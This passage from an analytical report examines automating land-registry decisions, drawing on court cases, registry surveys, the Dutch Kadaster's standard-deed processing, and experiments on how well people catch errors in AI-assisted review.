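| Legal examination | In standard cases | It determines whether the entry follows | Often not | Yes, before entry | Needs legal reasons | A person, except for closed standard cases |
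| Drafting an interim order | The wording, mostly; the choice of order, often not | The order can preserve rank | Yes, by the applicant | Partly; the applicant may lose rank | Yes, and the applicant can appeal | Software drafts; a person chooses |
| Refusal | Sometimes | Yes, the application loses its place | Yes, by the applicant | Partly; the applicant may lose rank or face new law | Yes, and the applicant can appeal | A person, except perhaps for purely formal defects |
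| Entry | Only if the examination settled everything | Yes | Often not | Often not after a resale; the former owner loses | Weak, since an appeal can rarely undo it | A person, or software for safe cases after a warning to the owner |
| Correction | Only against a clear source | Often | Depends on who receives notice | Third parties may have relied on the old text | Usually needs consent or a court | Software proposes; a person decides |

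### Where simple checks become difficult

Time stamping is the easiest of these tasks to program, but it has some of the most serious effects. If two banks submit mortgages at 9:00:02 and 9:00:05, a clock records their order more reliably than a clerk with a stamp. Someone still has to decide beforehand whether an application arrives when its upload starts or when it finishes, because a long deed that starts uploading first may finish after a short one. The registry should also send a receipt at once, so that the bank can object while its staff still remember when they filed.

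A completeness check can do harm if the program refuses to accept an incomplete application. In slides on Estonian case law, the judge Pilving describes an applicant for a weapons permit who could not get an appointment in time for the required psychiatrist's certificate. The police portal would not accept the application without it. Estonia's Supreme Court excused the late filing because authorities must accept incomplete applications and set a deadline for completing them. But the majority did not find the portal's design unlawful. In a land registry, excusing a late filing might not help, because another creditor could have taken the better rank in the meantime. It is safer to accept the application, record the time, and list what is missing. According to *Preventive control of legality*, a questionnaire by the European Land Registry Association (ELRA), Finnish registrars already send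 applicants a notice stating what is incomplete, the deadline, and what happens if they ignore it.

Checks before registration mostly concern what Thomas, Low and Griggs, in *Designing an Automated Torrens System*, call proof of identity, proof of ownership and proof of authority to deal. A title registry can check ownership against its own records. It needs outside evidence to check identity and authority, so an exact match between two names does not prove that they belong to the same person.

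In a 1915 case from British Columbia, a man who held a power of attorney tried to assign his principal's mortgage to himself, and the registrar refused to register the assignment. A lower court thought the registrar should not have questioned the attorney's act, but the appeal court sided with the registrar. Watt (2024), in *Case Law Review*, uses the case to support the principle that "the Registrar is not a Robot". He acknowledges that the case law is largely old, Australian and made up of non-binding remarks. A program that checked only whether the power of attorney covered mortgages would have accepted the assignment. A rule that flags attorneys who benefit from their own acts is easy to add, but only if someone anticipates the need for it.

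The Bundesgerichtshof's *Beschluss V ZB 28/25* (2025) shows that a registry can miss a problem of authority without any software. At the federal public prosecutor's request, a registry entered a mortgage of €31,704.90 on a convicted man's share of a property to secure the costs of his trial. The prosecutor had no power to collect court costs on their own, so the mortgage never came into existence, and the courts ordered an objection to the entry. A program that checked a list of authorised bodies might have made the same mistake, because prosecutors may request mortgages for other purposes. This one had already obtained a mortgage for €150,000 on the same property. The list would have to record each body's powers by type of claim, but once that rule was written correctly, the program would apply it every time.

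Fraud detection is hard to automate because fraud is rare. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 applications are forged, and that a system catches 8 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It produces about 1,008 alerts, of which 8 are real. Automatically refusing the flagged applications would hold up about 1,000 honest applicants and still miss two forgeries. *How Far Should AI Go in Registry Decision-Making?*, by Foster Moore, a company that sells registry software, recommends using fraud scores only to support human review. That seems right, provided that staff do not treat the absence of an alert as proof that an application is genuine.

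Writing an interim order is much easier than deciding whether to issue one. A language model can draft a letter setting a deadline to cure any defect. But if the applicant cannot cure the defect retroactively, as in the Bundesgerichtshof's Hesse case, the letter may leave them waiting for weeks, mistakenly believing that their place in the queue is safe.

Automatically correcting a register can harm people who relied on the error, even when the source document is clear. Suppose a register shows a mortgage of €25,000 instead of €250,000, and a second bank lends money relying on that entry. Inserting the missing zero could eliminate the second bank's security. Hungarian law requires the consent of anyone in that bank's position, even if the error arose when the authority moved its records to a new computer system.

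How much of the legal examination can be automated depends on how much the registrar has to examine. According to an analysis by Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, the Hungarian registry checks whether the required documents exist and meet the statutory requirements, but may not decide questions of civil law. That leaves less judgement to automate than in Spain, where the registrar examines whether a transaction is valid. In Denmark, the Court of Land Registration's *Digitalisation of Justice* (2021) identifies two signs of the applications that most need a person, a lot of text and a difference from what the court expected. The Danish parliament considered abolishing the legal review of marriage contracts but decided to keep it.

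### Automating approvals and leaving refusals to people

A common proposal is to let software approve applications and have a person look at anything it would refuse. Finlex's *Laki verotusmenettelystä annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), a Finnish tax law, contains a version of this. It lets software grant some requests for review, for instance when the taxpayer has supplied new evidence. Finnish Customs does not use automated decisions to impose sanctions on its customers. Not every authority is this cautious about refusals. The Finnish Legal Register Centre's page *Automated decision-making* explains how to request a review of an automated negative decision.

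The proposal makes good sense for welfare benefits. If software wrongly grants a household €200 towards its heating, the state loses money it may get back, but a wrong refusal may leave the household cold while it waits for an appeal. Approval seldom harms anyone else, so having a person check the refusals uses staff time where mistakes do the most harm.

Suppose a fraudster forges an owner's signature and sells a €300,000 house to an innocent buyer. The documents in the file are all consistent, so the software approves the transfer. Because the application seems to be in order, no official looks at it, and nobody who knows about the transfer has a reason to complain.

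How quickly the owner loses the house depends on the country. Under immediate indefeasibility, an innocent buyer is safe as soon as the registry enters the purchase, even if the seller's signature was forged. Arruñada (2010), in *Electronic Titling*, described New Zealand's system this way, with some exceptions developed by judges. Under deferred indefeasibility, which Ontario adopted in 2006, the first buyer can still lose the house and only the next one is protected. German law has a similar effect here, because a buyer who dealt with an impostor does not become the owner, but someone who later buys from that buyer in good faith can. A deferred rule therefore gives the owner until the house is sold again to discover the fraud.

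Reversing the proposal, so that software refuses and people approve, would not be safe either. In the Bundesgerichtshof's *V ZB 10/23*, a registry correctly refused to record the division of a building into flats because a certificate was missing. The owner produced it on appeal. The court treated the appeal as a new application, so a permit requirement that had since come into force applied. The owner at least knew about the refusal and could respond, unlike the victim of a forged transfer.

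A more useful test is who could lose from a decision and whether that person has agreed to it. Finland's exception for granted requests that concern no other party is close to this test. But even a request that seems harmless can be dangerous. If a registry sends warnings to the owner's recorded address, a fraudster might first change that address so that the owner doesn't receive them.

Advocates of automatic approval can still reasonably reply that a registrar who sees the same well-forged documents as the software will probably approve them too, and that having people read every routine approval leaves them less time for the doubtful ones. Protection then has to come from information outside the file. Arruñada suggests that the system could notify people with registered rights, and even ask for their consent, before it makes any relevant change. An owner who is notified can stop a forgery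 that no examiner would have spotted. But honest buyers have to wait for an answer, and someone has to decide what to do when no one replies.

Company registers face the same problem on a shorter timescale. According to CMS's *Hungary to implement new laws on registration and termination procedures*, Hungary will make most changes to company data automatic from 1 January 2027. The system will not check whether the documents are lawful. The company's own lawyer must check beforehand that the data matches the documents, and courts will supervise afterwards. That is adequate for a wrongly recorded office address, but a falsely registered director could sign a loan the next day, before a court has reviewed the change.

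### The arguments for reserving examination to people

Registrars and notaries argue that examination is a legal judgement. Two applications show how far this is true. In the first, a woman who has owned her flat for five years borrows €200,000 from a bank. The bank uses a form the registry has approved, both parties sign electronically, and the register shows no restriction on the flat.

The second is the deed from the Hesse case. It named two plots as the property to be divided, and the attached plans showed a building standing on both. A certificate filed with the deed mentioned only one of the plots in its subject line. The registry asked the owner which plot she meant to divide and pointed out that she might first have to combine the two.

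Lawyers made most of the legal judgements about the mortgage when they approved the form. The remaining work is a series of comparisons, plus the question of whether the woman understood and wanted the loan, which neither software nor a registrar looking at a file can really answer. The deed still required legal judgement from the registrar. Some courts and scholars would let an owner retroactively clarify an unclear declaration but not supply a missing one, so the registrar had to decide whether the declaration was unclear or missing before knowing which rule applied.

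The University of Tartu's law faculty argues that an official classifies the facts legally and explains why some of them matter, so that others can follow how the file led to the result. For an automated decision, it says, one can often describe which rules or parameters the system applied, but not why they were relevant to the case. This is a strong objection to using a learned system on the Hesse deed, but a much weaker one for the mortgage, where a list of the conditions and the evidence for each would be a sufficient explanation. The faculty adds that a human decision has an identifiable author who can be held responsible. A registry could partly meet this concern by naming the person who is responsible for each rule.

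The notaries' version of the argument may soon be outdated. The *AI Handbook for European Notaries* (2025), from the CNUE, the council that represents Europe's notaries, concludes that AI cannot and should not replace core notarial work. It would let AI look for missing or conflicting clauses, as long as the notary still reviews the document. But it bases "should not" on the deficiencies of current systems, and it covers technology only up to February 2025. Notaries also have an interest in the conclusion. A reason that would still hold if the software improved is that people who may lose property are owed a decision by someone who is accountable for it.

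Another argument is that trust in technology is not legal certainty. Vos (2025), a Dutch registrar, makes it in *AI*, a presentation to European colleagues. A valid electronic signature shows only that somebody used the right card and code, so it would still be technically valid if the woman's son had used them to mortgage her flat. But a registrar would see the same valid signature, so the argument supports better identification more than it supports human examination. The argument has more force in the case of the Hesse deed, because nobody doubted that the documents were genuine and the registry still could not tell what the owner wanted.

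Legal certainty also means different things for later buyers and existing owners. A later buyer relies on public faith, which the law can attach to an entry whether software or a registrar made it, so automation need not reduce the buyer's certainty. The existing owner depends on somebody stopping a bad application, and so has much more to lose if the examination becomes weaker.

Foster Moore contrasts legal certainty with AI's reliance on probability and argues that authority "cannot be delegated to probability". This argument does not apply to fixed rules, which produce the same answer each time. Registrars also rely on probability, since they can never be completely certain that a signature is genuine. The bigger problem with learned systems is that a registry may not know how often they are wrong, or in which cases.

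### The arguments for automation

The best argument for automation is consistency. A program will check a mortgage the same way on a Friday afternoon as on a Monday morning. But it will apply a bad rule just as consistently. Suppose a programmer forgets that both owners of a jointly owned flat must consent to a mortgage. If the registry enters 40 mortgages on such flats a day without checking for both consents, it will have made 2,400 doubtful entries after 60 working days. A registrar who misunderstood the rule in the same way would affect only their own files. The program's mistakes are easier to trace, because the registry can search for every mortgage to which it applied the faulty rule, but some of the flats may have new owners by then.

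Consistency was of little use for the Hesse deed while the legal question was open. Now that the Bundesgerichtshof has decided it, a registry could write a rule that flags any division covering two plots without a declaration combining them. A person would still have to read the deed to check whether it makes such a declaration in unusual words.

Advocates also point out that delay harms legal certainty. A bank may not pay out until its mortgage is registered, and until then the woman does not know whether she can pay for her repairs. XpatLoop's *E-ING* (2025) reports that Hungary's new system can process certain applications within an hour. HM Land Registry's *Automation in land registration* (2021) says that automating some tasks would free expert caseworkers for more technical ones. This is a convincing case for automating the standard mortgage, although part of the saving may come from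 shifting work to lawyers. In New Zealand, lawyers had to certify that they had checked identity, authority and compliance with the law, and keep the evidence. Arruñada reports that this took so much time and money that some firms gave up property work.

A faster registry would hardly have helped the owner in Hesse, since the registry had replied within two days. The deed was signed on 17 March 2022, eight weeks before the permit requirement took effect. If the notary's software had flagged the two plot numbers that day, she would have had time to combine them. Such a warning needs no legal authority and takes no decision away from the registrar.

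The last argument, which Estonia's ministry makes in defence of its bill, is that people err too. The invalid mortgage for court costs is a good example. Arruñada also notes that many registrars have poor incentives, which can lead to costly delays or careless approval. A registry should therefore compare software with human examination instead of assuming that the latter is sound, though none of this shows that software would do better. For standard mortgages, a registry can have both check the same files and count the errors. This is harder for ambiguous deeds, where two competent registrars may disagree.

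An average error rate can also hide the worst cases. New Zealand's system moved most of the human examination to lawyers, each paid by one of the parties. They changed the register directly, subject only to automatic checks. Arruñada argues that making lawyers responsible may have improved the average application while making it easier for the few dishonest lawyers to commit fraud. Staff checked some entries afterwards, but by then the registrar had only limited power to correct them.

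## Experiments on whether people catch a system's errors

A registry that has a registrar approve every draft assumes that the registrar will notice the software's errors. Researchers have tested versions of this assumption on police officers, bankers, doctors and law students. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, compared 41 oversight policies with the evidence then available and criticized them for assuming that people can oversee an algorithm effectively.

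Green's critique predates the AI Act and the language models that registries are now considering. Later experiments are less uniformly discouraging, but they are easy to misread because people can go wrong with advice in several ways. Suppose software recommends refusing a mortgage because a power of attorney has expired. If the software misread the date and the registrar follows its wrong advice, that is automation bias. If the software read the date correctly but the registrar enters the mortgage, rejecting good advice, psychologists call it algorithm aversion. A registrar who follows such recommendations only when they confirm an existing suspicion of the applicant is relying on the software selectively.

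### Advice that fits one's own view

In two early Dutch experiments on public-sector decisions, participants judged teachers using a prediction of performance that contradicted other evidence. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. In the second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person again made no significant difference.

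These experiments defined automation bias narrowly, as trusting an algorithm more than an equivalent human adviser. A registrar who approves a colleague's faulty draft as readily as a program's would show no bias by this definition, but the register would still contain the error. The result on stereotypes is more worrying for a registry that uses fraud alerts. If registrars take an alert seriously when a company's founder has a foreign name and dismiss it otherwise, the same software will delay some honest applicants and let some fraudsters through.

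Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Just Like I Thought*, tested 124 Dutch police officers. Each officer read up to three descriptions of a crime, such as the robbery of a cash machine, and chose one of two places to intercept the offenders. A mock AI system sometimes recommended the place that experienced officers would have picked, such as the one near the motorway, and sometimes the other. Half of the experimental groups also saw a short explanation.

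Officers' trust in the recommendation was modestly higher when it matched professional judgement, averaging about 5.3 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.9 when it did not. The more they trusted a recommendation, the more likely they were to follow it. Explanations had no significant effect on trust. The study cannot show whether the officers chose well, because the crimes were fictional and neither place was correct. Only about a third of the roughly 400 officers invited were in the sample.

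This result is partly reassuring for oversight. An officer who goes against a recommendation because it contradicts experience is doing what an overseer should do, provided the experience is sound. The danger is in errors that match the officer's experience. A registrar who has seen hundreds of valid powers of attorney from the same bank will probably not question a program that accepts the next one, even if it is invalid.

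### Good advice that people reject

The largest of these experiments comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recorded how well 528 people in Italy and Germany added up numbers for five minutes and whether they chose to return borrowed money in a game.

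The researchers then presented these people as job or loan applicants to 1,411 human resources and banking professionals. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" system that took gender and nationality into account, and the rest had advice from a "fair" one that did not. Participants were told which kind of system they had and what it meant for discrimination. They earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

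Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Even when the system gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, slightly more often than chance. Participants with advice earned no more than those without it. Participants followed the fair system no more often than the discriminatory one.

The advice still changed whom participants chose. Participants without advice tended to favour women. Those advised by the fair system showed no such tendency, while those advised by the generic system favoured men and discriminated against Italians. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices by about the same amount in every group. People can therefore reject much of a system's good advice and still be influenced by its bias, even after a warning.

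The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, but participants had little incentive to correct unfair advice. They earned money for picking people who performed well, not for making fair choices, and the generic system was somewhat more accurate than the fair one. Registrars have a legal duty to apply the same conditions to everyone, which may make them more likely to resist a biased recommendation.

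In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described problems that registry staff would recognise. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system. They put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had turned out well. Registrars may wait years to learn that an entry was wrong.

### Wrong advice that people accept

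Experts also accept wrong advice. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestion was wrong.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without seeing a language model's answer. Their accuracy was 70.8% without it and 82.6% with it. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 64.3% of the time, so physicians rejected correct advice in more than a third of these cases.

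The model cited sources, and the physicians rated whether each one supported the model's answer. When they judged that at least one did, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they judged that none did. But they also resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when at least one source seemed supportive, compared with 92% when none did. Citations that looked supportive were persuasive whether the answer was right or wrong, though some of this difference may arise because a doctor who already believes an answer is more likely to find that a source supports it.

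A registrar could easily face the same difficulty. Suppose a program reports that a power of attorney covers the sale of a house, and highlights a sentence that allows the attorney to "dispose of all assets". The document does contain that sentence, but a clause four pages later excludes land. The highlighted sentence makes the registrar more confident in a conclusion that is wrong.

Some registries might prefer to have people review only the cases in which the software is unsure. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) included a test on 122 questions on which the model had low confidence. When participants saw the model's two most likely answers, their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had got right, but did not rise significantly on those it had got wrong. They had limited ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones, adopting the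 model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was correct and 61% when it was not. If a registry sends doubtful files to a registrar together with the software's best guess, the guess may undo some of the benefit of sending them.

Training may help people catch a system's errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at the United States Military Academy were less likely than members of the public to switch their answers after receiving advice. The paper suggests that the cadets' training in the use of AI might explain the difference, but it did not test this. Cadets differ from the public in many other ways, and switching less often is an advantage only when the advice is wrong.

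### Law students checking court filings

The experiment that most resembles registry work took place in California. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), law students checked whether debt collectors' filings met a list of legal requirements. A court gives a default judgment when the defendant does not respond. In Los Angeles, only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases respond, so hardly anyone points out defects in the claims. A land registry has a similar problem when someone forges the signature of an owner who knows nothing about the sale.

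The researchers first audited 188 cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted judgment. In 4% of them, a major defect, such as a claim that was too old, should have prevented any judgment. In 10% the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32% the collector should have corrected the filing first. The court's research attorneys had an average of four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements in files of about 55 pages.

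In the experiment, 66 law students received 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. For each case, they decided whether each of seven requirements was satisfied. Some worked alone, while others used a language-model assistant that recommended an answer for each requirement and quoted the passages it relied on, with links to the original pages.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about a quarter faster. The gains were largest where they had to search many pages for a particular fact. Assisted students were right 88% of the time about the date of the debtor's last payment, which determines whether the claim is too old, compared with 78% for unaided students. The gain was smaller and not statistically significant for the chain of title, the sequence of companies that had bought the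 debt. That requirement calls for more reasoning and is the one most like tracing ownership in a register of deeds.

An average like this can be misleading for a registry, where missed defects matter most. Much of the improvement came from students rejecting fewer valid filings. In the reviews where a defect should have prevented judgment altogether, unaided students caught 8 of 11 and assisted students caught 9 of 11. When amounts exceeded the original claim, unaided students caught 11 of 18 and assisted students caught 17 of 18. Assisted students did slightly worse on unsupported debtor addresses, catching 12 of 19 compared with 13 of 19 for unaided students. The numbers are too small to show much about any single type of defect.

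On several requirements, assisted students over-relied on the assistant, accepting mistakes that unaided students had avoided. But they corrected most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost through over-reliance. On six of the seven requirements, students working with the assistant scored slightly higher than either unaided students or the assistant alone, although Worledge and colleagues could not rule out chance as the explanation for the advantage over the assistant.

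The court had refused none of the 92 requests for judgment in the experiment's original sample, although six had major defects. The unaided students rejected such cases far more often. They had more time than court staff and an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure did not use. A registry that wants fewer errors could try a better checklist and more time per file before buying software.

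The findings call for some caution because the students were new to the work and the correct answers came from a majority vote of other law students. If a student ran out of time, the website recorded every unanswered requirement as satisfied, which may have hurt the slower, unaided group more. The assistant used GPT-4.1, which is far behind current models. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes might be harder for a person to see.

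When Worledge and colleagues also replaced defendants' names with names typical of different ethnic groups and genders, the assistant's average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. This is a better result than in the Commission's experiment, probably because a payment date leaves much less room for prejudice than a choice between two job applicants. The test covered only the software, so it does not show how students would have treated the same names.

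### Tested remedies

Explanations have not helped much. They made no significant difference to the Dutch police officers' trust. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested text, visual and combined explanations of a crime-prediction system on retired police officers and on people without police experience. The combined version increased the retired officers' trust but did not improve their decisions, and no version led people to trust the system to the degree it deserved. An explanation describes why the software reached its conclusion, and it can sound plausible even when the conclusion is wrong.

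Showing people evidence seems to work better, at least if the software doesn't also show its conclusion. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with different kinds of help from an AI system. When they saw only search results and the evidence the system had selected, they were right 79.3% of the time on claims the system had judged correctly, against 61.5% without help. On claims it had misjudged, they did no worse than without help. Some displays helped more when the system was right but did more harm when it was wrong, so they brought no overall gain. The system had relatively low confidence in its verdicts on these claims, and its evidence may have been useful even where its verdict was wrong.

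This may also explain why the physicians' citations did harm. They came with an answer, so the reader was looking for support for a conclusion already on the screen. A registry could instead highlight the seller's name in the deed and in the register and let the registrar decide whether they match. This would be somewhat slower, since the Californian students worked faster with a display that recommended an answer. The registrar would also still depend on the software to find the right passages, and anyone who read only the highlighted clauses would miss a revocation it had not highlighted.

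The benefit of deciding before seeing the advice is less clear. The cadets and the public answered first and could then change their answers, and the study of physicians compared their answers with and without the model. Many people still switched to a wrong answer, so forming a view first is evidently not enough protection. But neither study compared people who decided first with people who saw the advice immediately, so deciding first may still reduce errors.

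Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing functions, because they make people think before accepting an output. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several of them in AI-assisted writing. It measured how often people missed errors in the system's plans and drafts, and how often they changed material that was already correct. Some of the differences in over-reliance between the groups were not statistically significant, so a registry should not assume that any extra step will reduce over-reliance. According to research cited in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the most effective designs get people to verify the output independently. A person can tick a box that says "I have checked this draft" without doing so.

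These researchers have so far used files with known errors mainly to measure oversight. A registry could also use such files to improve it, by regularly mixing them into the queue and telling registrars afterwards which ones they missed. This would supply the feedback that the Commission's interviewees lacked. The experiments described here do not show whether it would keep registrars alert for years or only during the weeks when they expected a test.

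The same goes for time and workload. Laux and Ruschemeier count workload among the causes of automation bias, and they mention slowing the pace of decisions as one proposal for reducing other biases in American courts. In the Californian experiment, everyone had ten minutes. Its researchers thought that with less time the assistant might help people catch relatively more defects, because unaided reviewers would not finish. But a very short limit could also leave people no time to open the quoted page. A registrar with 72 seconds per file is in a different position from those students, so the registry would have to test that pace itself.

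### A registrar and a program together

The numbers in this example are invented. A registry receives 10,000 applications, of which it should refuse 50. A registrar working alone catches 60% of these and lets 20 become wrong entries. A program working alone catches 80% and misses 10.

When the two work together, the program flags the applications it would refuse, and the registrar also reviews the ones it would approve. If the registrar catches 60% of the program's 10 misses, 4 wrong entries remain, but 8 remain if the registrar has come to trust the program and catches only 20%.

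| Who checks the applications | Wrong entries |
|---|---|
| Registrar alone | 20 |
| Program alone | 10 |
| Both, and the registrar catches 60% of the program's misses | 4 |
| Both, and the registrar catches 20% of the program's misses | 8 |
| Both, and the registrar catches 20% of the misses but also dismisses 10% of the program's correct warnings | 12 |

With the program, the register would contain 8 wrong entries instead of 20, but a test of the registrar alone would show only that detection had fallen from 60% to 20%. Evidence of automation bias therefore shows that the registry is losing two-thirds of what careful review could add, since the registrar now catches 2 of the 10 errors the program misses instead of 6, but not that the registry should remove the program.

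The result depends on the quality of the program. If it caught only 40% of the bad applications, it would miss 30. A trusting registrar would catch 6 of those, leaving 24 wrong entries, more than there would be without the program. A registry needs to know how the registrar and the program each perform alone and how they perform together on comparable files. The Californian researchers made this comparison, which is more informative than a figure for either one alone.

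The example also assumes that the registrar never overrules a correct warning, which the Commission's experiment makes doubtful. In the last row of the table, the registrar dismisses 4 of the program's 40 correct warnings, and the two together do worse than the program alone.

Another assumption is that the registrar can find the program's misses about as easily as other errors. If the program mostly fails on strangely worded deeds, a person may catch nearly all of its misses. If it fails on excellent forgeries, a registrar who sees the same documents may catch none of the 10. The 60% that the registrar catches alone does not show which case applies.

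The table also leaves out wrongly refused applications. If the pair refused 1% of the 9,950 sound applications, about 100 people would have to wait or appeal. The table counts all wrong entries equally, although 8 misspelt names are a smaller problem than one fraudulent transfer of a house.

The example also shows why review is so tiring. If the program raises no false alarms, it approves 9,960 applications, and about one in a thousand of these is bad. A registrar who reviews 200 a day would see a bad one roughly once a week. In the Californian experiment, by contrast, the assistant was wrong about the last payment date in about 13% of reviews, so students were often reminded that it could fail. Registrars working with a good program may well catch a smaller share of errors than the students did.

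Rare errors are also hard to measure. Nobody knows in advance which 10 applications the program has missed, and even an auditor who found them all would have only 10 cases for telling a careful registrar from a trusting one. A registry that runs the kind of practical test Langer and colleagues describe therefore has good reason to plant known errors. But if every tenth file is faulty, registrars will probably be more suspicious than they are in their normal work. The registry could instead plant fewer errors over several months, which would take longer but give a more realistic result.

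### How far the findings apply to registrars

None of these experiments used registrars. The Californian students' task was the closest to a registrar's, because they checked documents against legal requirements while the person with the most to lose was absent.

Some of these findings probably apply to registrars. Radiologists and physicians accepted wrong advice in their own fields, so legal training alone is unlikely to protect registrars from doing the same. Software that finds and quotes a fact in a long file helped the students and will probably help registrars too. Registrars are probably also more likely to approve a draft that fits what they already believe.

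The percentages from these experiments cannot be applied directly to registrars. Registrars do this work for years and know which notaries are careful, which could make them quicker to notice something unusual or quicker to approve what looks routine. They also have more at stake than most experimental participants, who risked at most a smaller payment. In Spain, for example, registrars are personally liable for damage they cause.

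The experiments also provide little evidence about forgery, because anyone who read the right pages could see the defects in the Californian filings, whereas reading the pages would not necessarily reveal a good forgery.

Registrars often have to do more than accept or reject an answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a language model's output can be partly correct, which makes over-reliance harder to measure. A draft interim order might correctly identify a missing declaration but wrongly assume, as the registry in the Hesse case did, that the owner can supply it retroactively. A registrar who corrects only the deadline before signing would count as having overridden the software, even though the serious mistake remains.

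Even a registry's own trial of its software could give misleading results. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models how an experiment's design can affect the people in it. In one of its models, judges become more responsive to an algorithm's recommendations as they see them in a larger share of cases. This result is theoretical but plausible. If a registry tests its software by showing drafts for half of the applications, registrars will keep practising without drafts on the other half. They may rely on the drafts more once every file has one, so the registry should repeat the test after the software has been in full use for some time.

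## What registries have automated: surveys and working systems

Some registries have let software make routine entries for years, including the Dutch Kadaster, which started in 2009. Registries' own reports are good evidence that such software works on a large scale, but much weaker evidence of how often it makes a wrong entry, because a registry can count only the errors that somebody finds.

### Surveys of land registries

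In 2023 ELRA asked land registries in 22 EU countries whether they used AI, whether their country had or planned laws on it, and what opportunities and risks they saw. *Artificial Intelligence developments* (Rekawek-Pachwicewicz, 2023) reports replies from 19 organisations in 17 countries, though the presentation lists 20 organisations in 18. Seven countries named AI projects, and only Finland named a national law on automated decisions.

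The results depended a lot on what people called AI. Estonia's example was machine translation of its public portal into English, and one of Croatia's was an algorithm that assigns new cases to employees by workload. Software in Finland and Sweden already decided some mortgage applications by itself, but the survey classed it as other IT, so neither country was among the seven. Yet the survey counted the Dutch system for standard deeds as AI, although it also follows written rules. The legal question had a similar problem. Sweden answered that it had no relevant law, although its Administrative Procedure Act already allowed automatic decisions.

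The cadastre survey that Neocleous presented in May 2026 is more recent but covered different topics. Of the 30 respondents, 40% offered fully digital land registry transactions and 46.7% offered partly digital ones. Eight (26.7%) were using or piloting AI for parcel validation. These figures don't measure how many decisions software makes. A transaction can be fully digital even if a registrar reads every document on a screen. Parcel validation presumably means checking data about plots, such as whether two boundaries overlap, which has little to do with whether the seller had the right to sell.

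Twelve of the respondents were also purely cadastral authorities, so their answers about land registration may describe somebody else's work.

The survey suggests that outsiders rarely check cadastral data. Twenty-seven respondents monitored its quality with internal consistency checks, but only four had regular external audits. Consistency checks can find overlapping plots, but not a plot that the records consistently assign to the wrong person.

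### Standard deeds in the Netherlands

The Kadaster keeps deeds in its public registers and summarises them by plot and owner in a "key register". People normally consult the key register, but it does not guarantee who owns what. Van der Vlist and De Man (2026) explain in *Wettelijke evaluatie Kadaster 2025*, the evaluation of the Kadaster that Dutch law requires every five years, that legal certainty comes from the deed. A copying mistake in the key register therefore does not normally change who owns a house, whereas in Germany an owner can lose the house if a good-faith buyer relies on a wrong entry.

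When a couple takes out a mortgage on a flat on their bank's usual terms, the Kadaster's registrar has already approved a model document for this type of deed. The notary fills in the model, which becomes the first part of the deed, and attaches a data file with every fact that will change the key register. The notary may write freely in the second part, for example about the terms of the loan, but may not include anything that would change the key register.

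*Verzamelwijziging Kadasterwet*, the Dutch government's explanatory memorandum to a bill amending the Land Registry Act, describes how the Kadaster processes a deed. The notary sends the deed to the Kadaster, where software checks that the model's wording is unchanged, then reads the data file and updates the key register. Some documents, such as cancellations and certificates of inheritance, have no free part.

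The free part is the most obvious weak point, because software that read only the data file would miss a clause there giving a neighbour a right of way. The Kadaster therefore runs another program that searches the free part for facts that belong in the register. According to the *Legal facts KIK 2nd part* page of the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, this program uses text patterns that people wrote and the registrar approved. No employee checks its results directly, but staff check a 2% sample. If the program finds such a fact, the deed presumably goes to an employee.

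The Kadaster tests these patterns on 83,414 deeds, which should reveal most problems with familiar wording. But it does not add new deeds to the set, so a phrase that notaries started using last year may not be in it.

At the Kadaster, software processes a deed if the notary has used an approved model correctly, and otherwise an employee does. Because the form of the document determines the route, the Kadaster does not need a program to predict which deeds will be difficult. The rule is easy to explain and check, but it does not detect fraud, since an impostor who deceives the notary can also use the standard form.

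The Kadaster was careful about new users from the start. It wrote in its 2009 rules, published in the Staatscourant, the Dutch official gazette, that it could tell whether a provider's documents met all the technical conditions only after processing several of them. For the same reason, a registry that opens an automatic route to hundreds of law firms could have staff check each firm's first applications.

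The Kadaster gives notaries a financial reason to use the models. In 2023 it charged €78.50 to register a mortgage deed automatically, €137.50 for an electronic deed that staff had to process, and €163.50 for a paper deed. The government estimates that automatic processing saves the work of about 68 full-time employees, or €5.5 million a year. The lower fee might occasionally tempt a notary to fit an unusual agreement into a standard model, although the notary remains responsible for the deed.

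The government wrote that software could fully process about 45% of deeds in mid-2023, while Van der Vlist and De Man put the automated share at almost 40% for 2023 and 2024. The government's figure may include deeds that qualified for automatic processing but did not go through it. The Kadaster expects to keep processing some deeds by hand because they are so complex.

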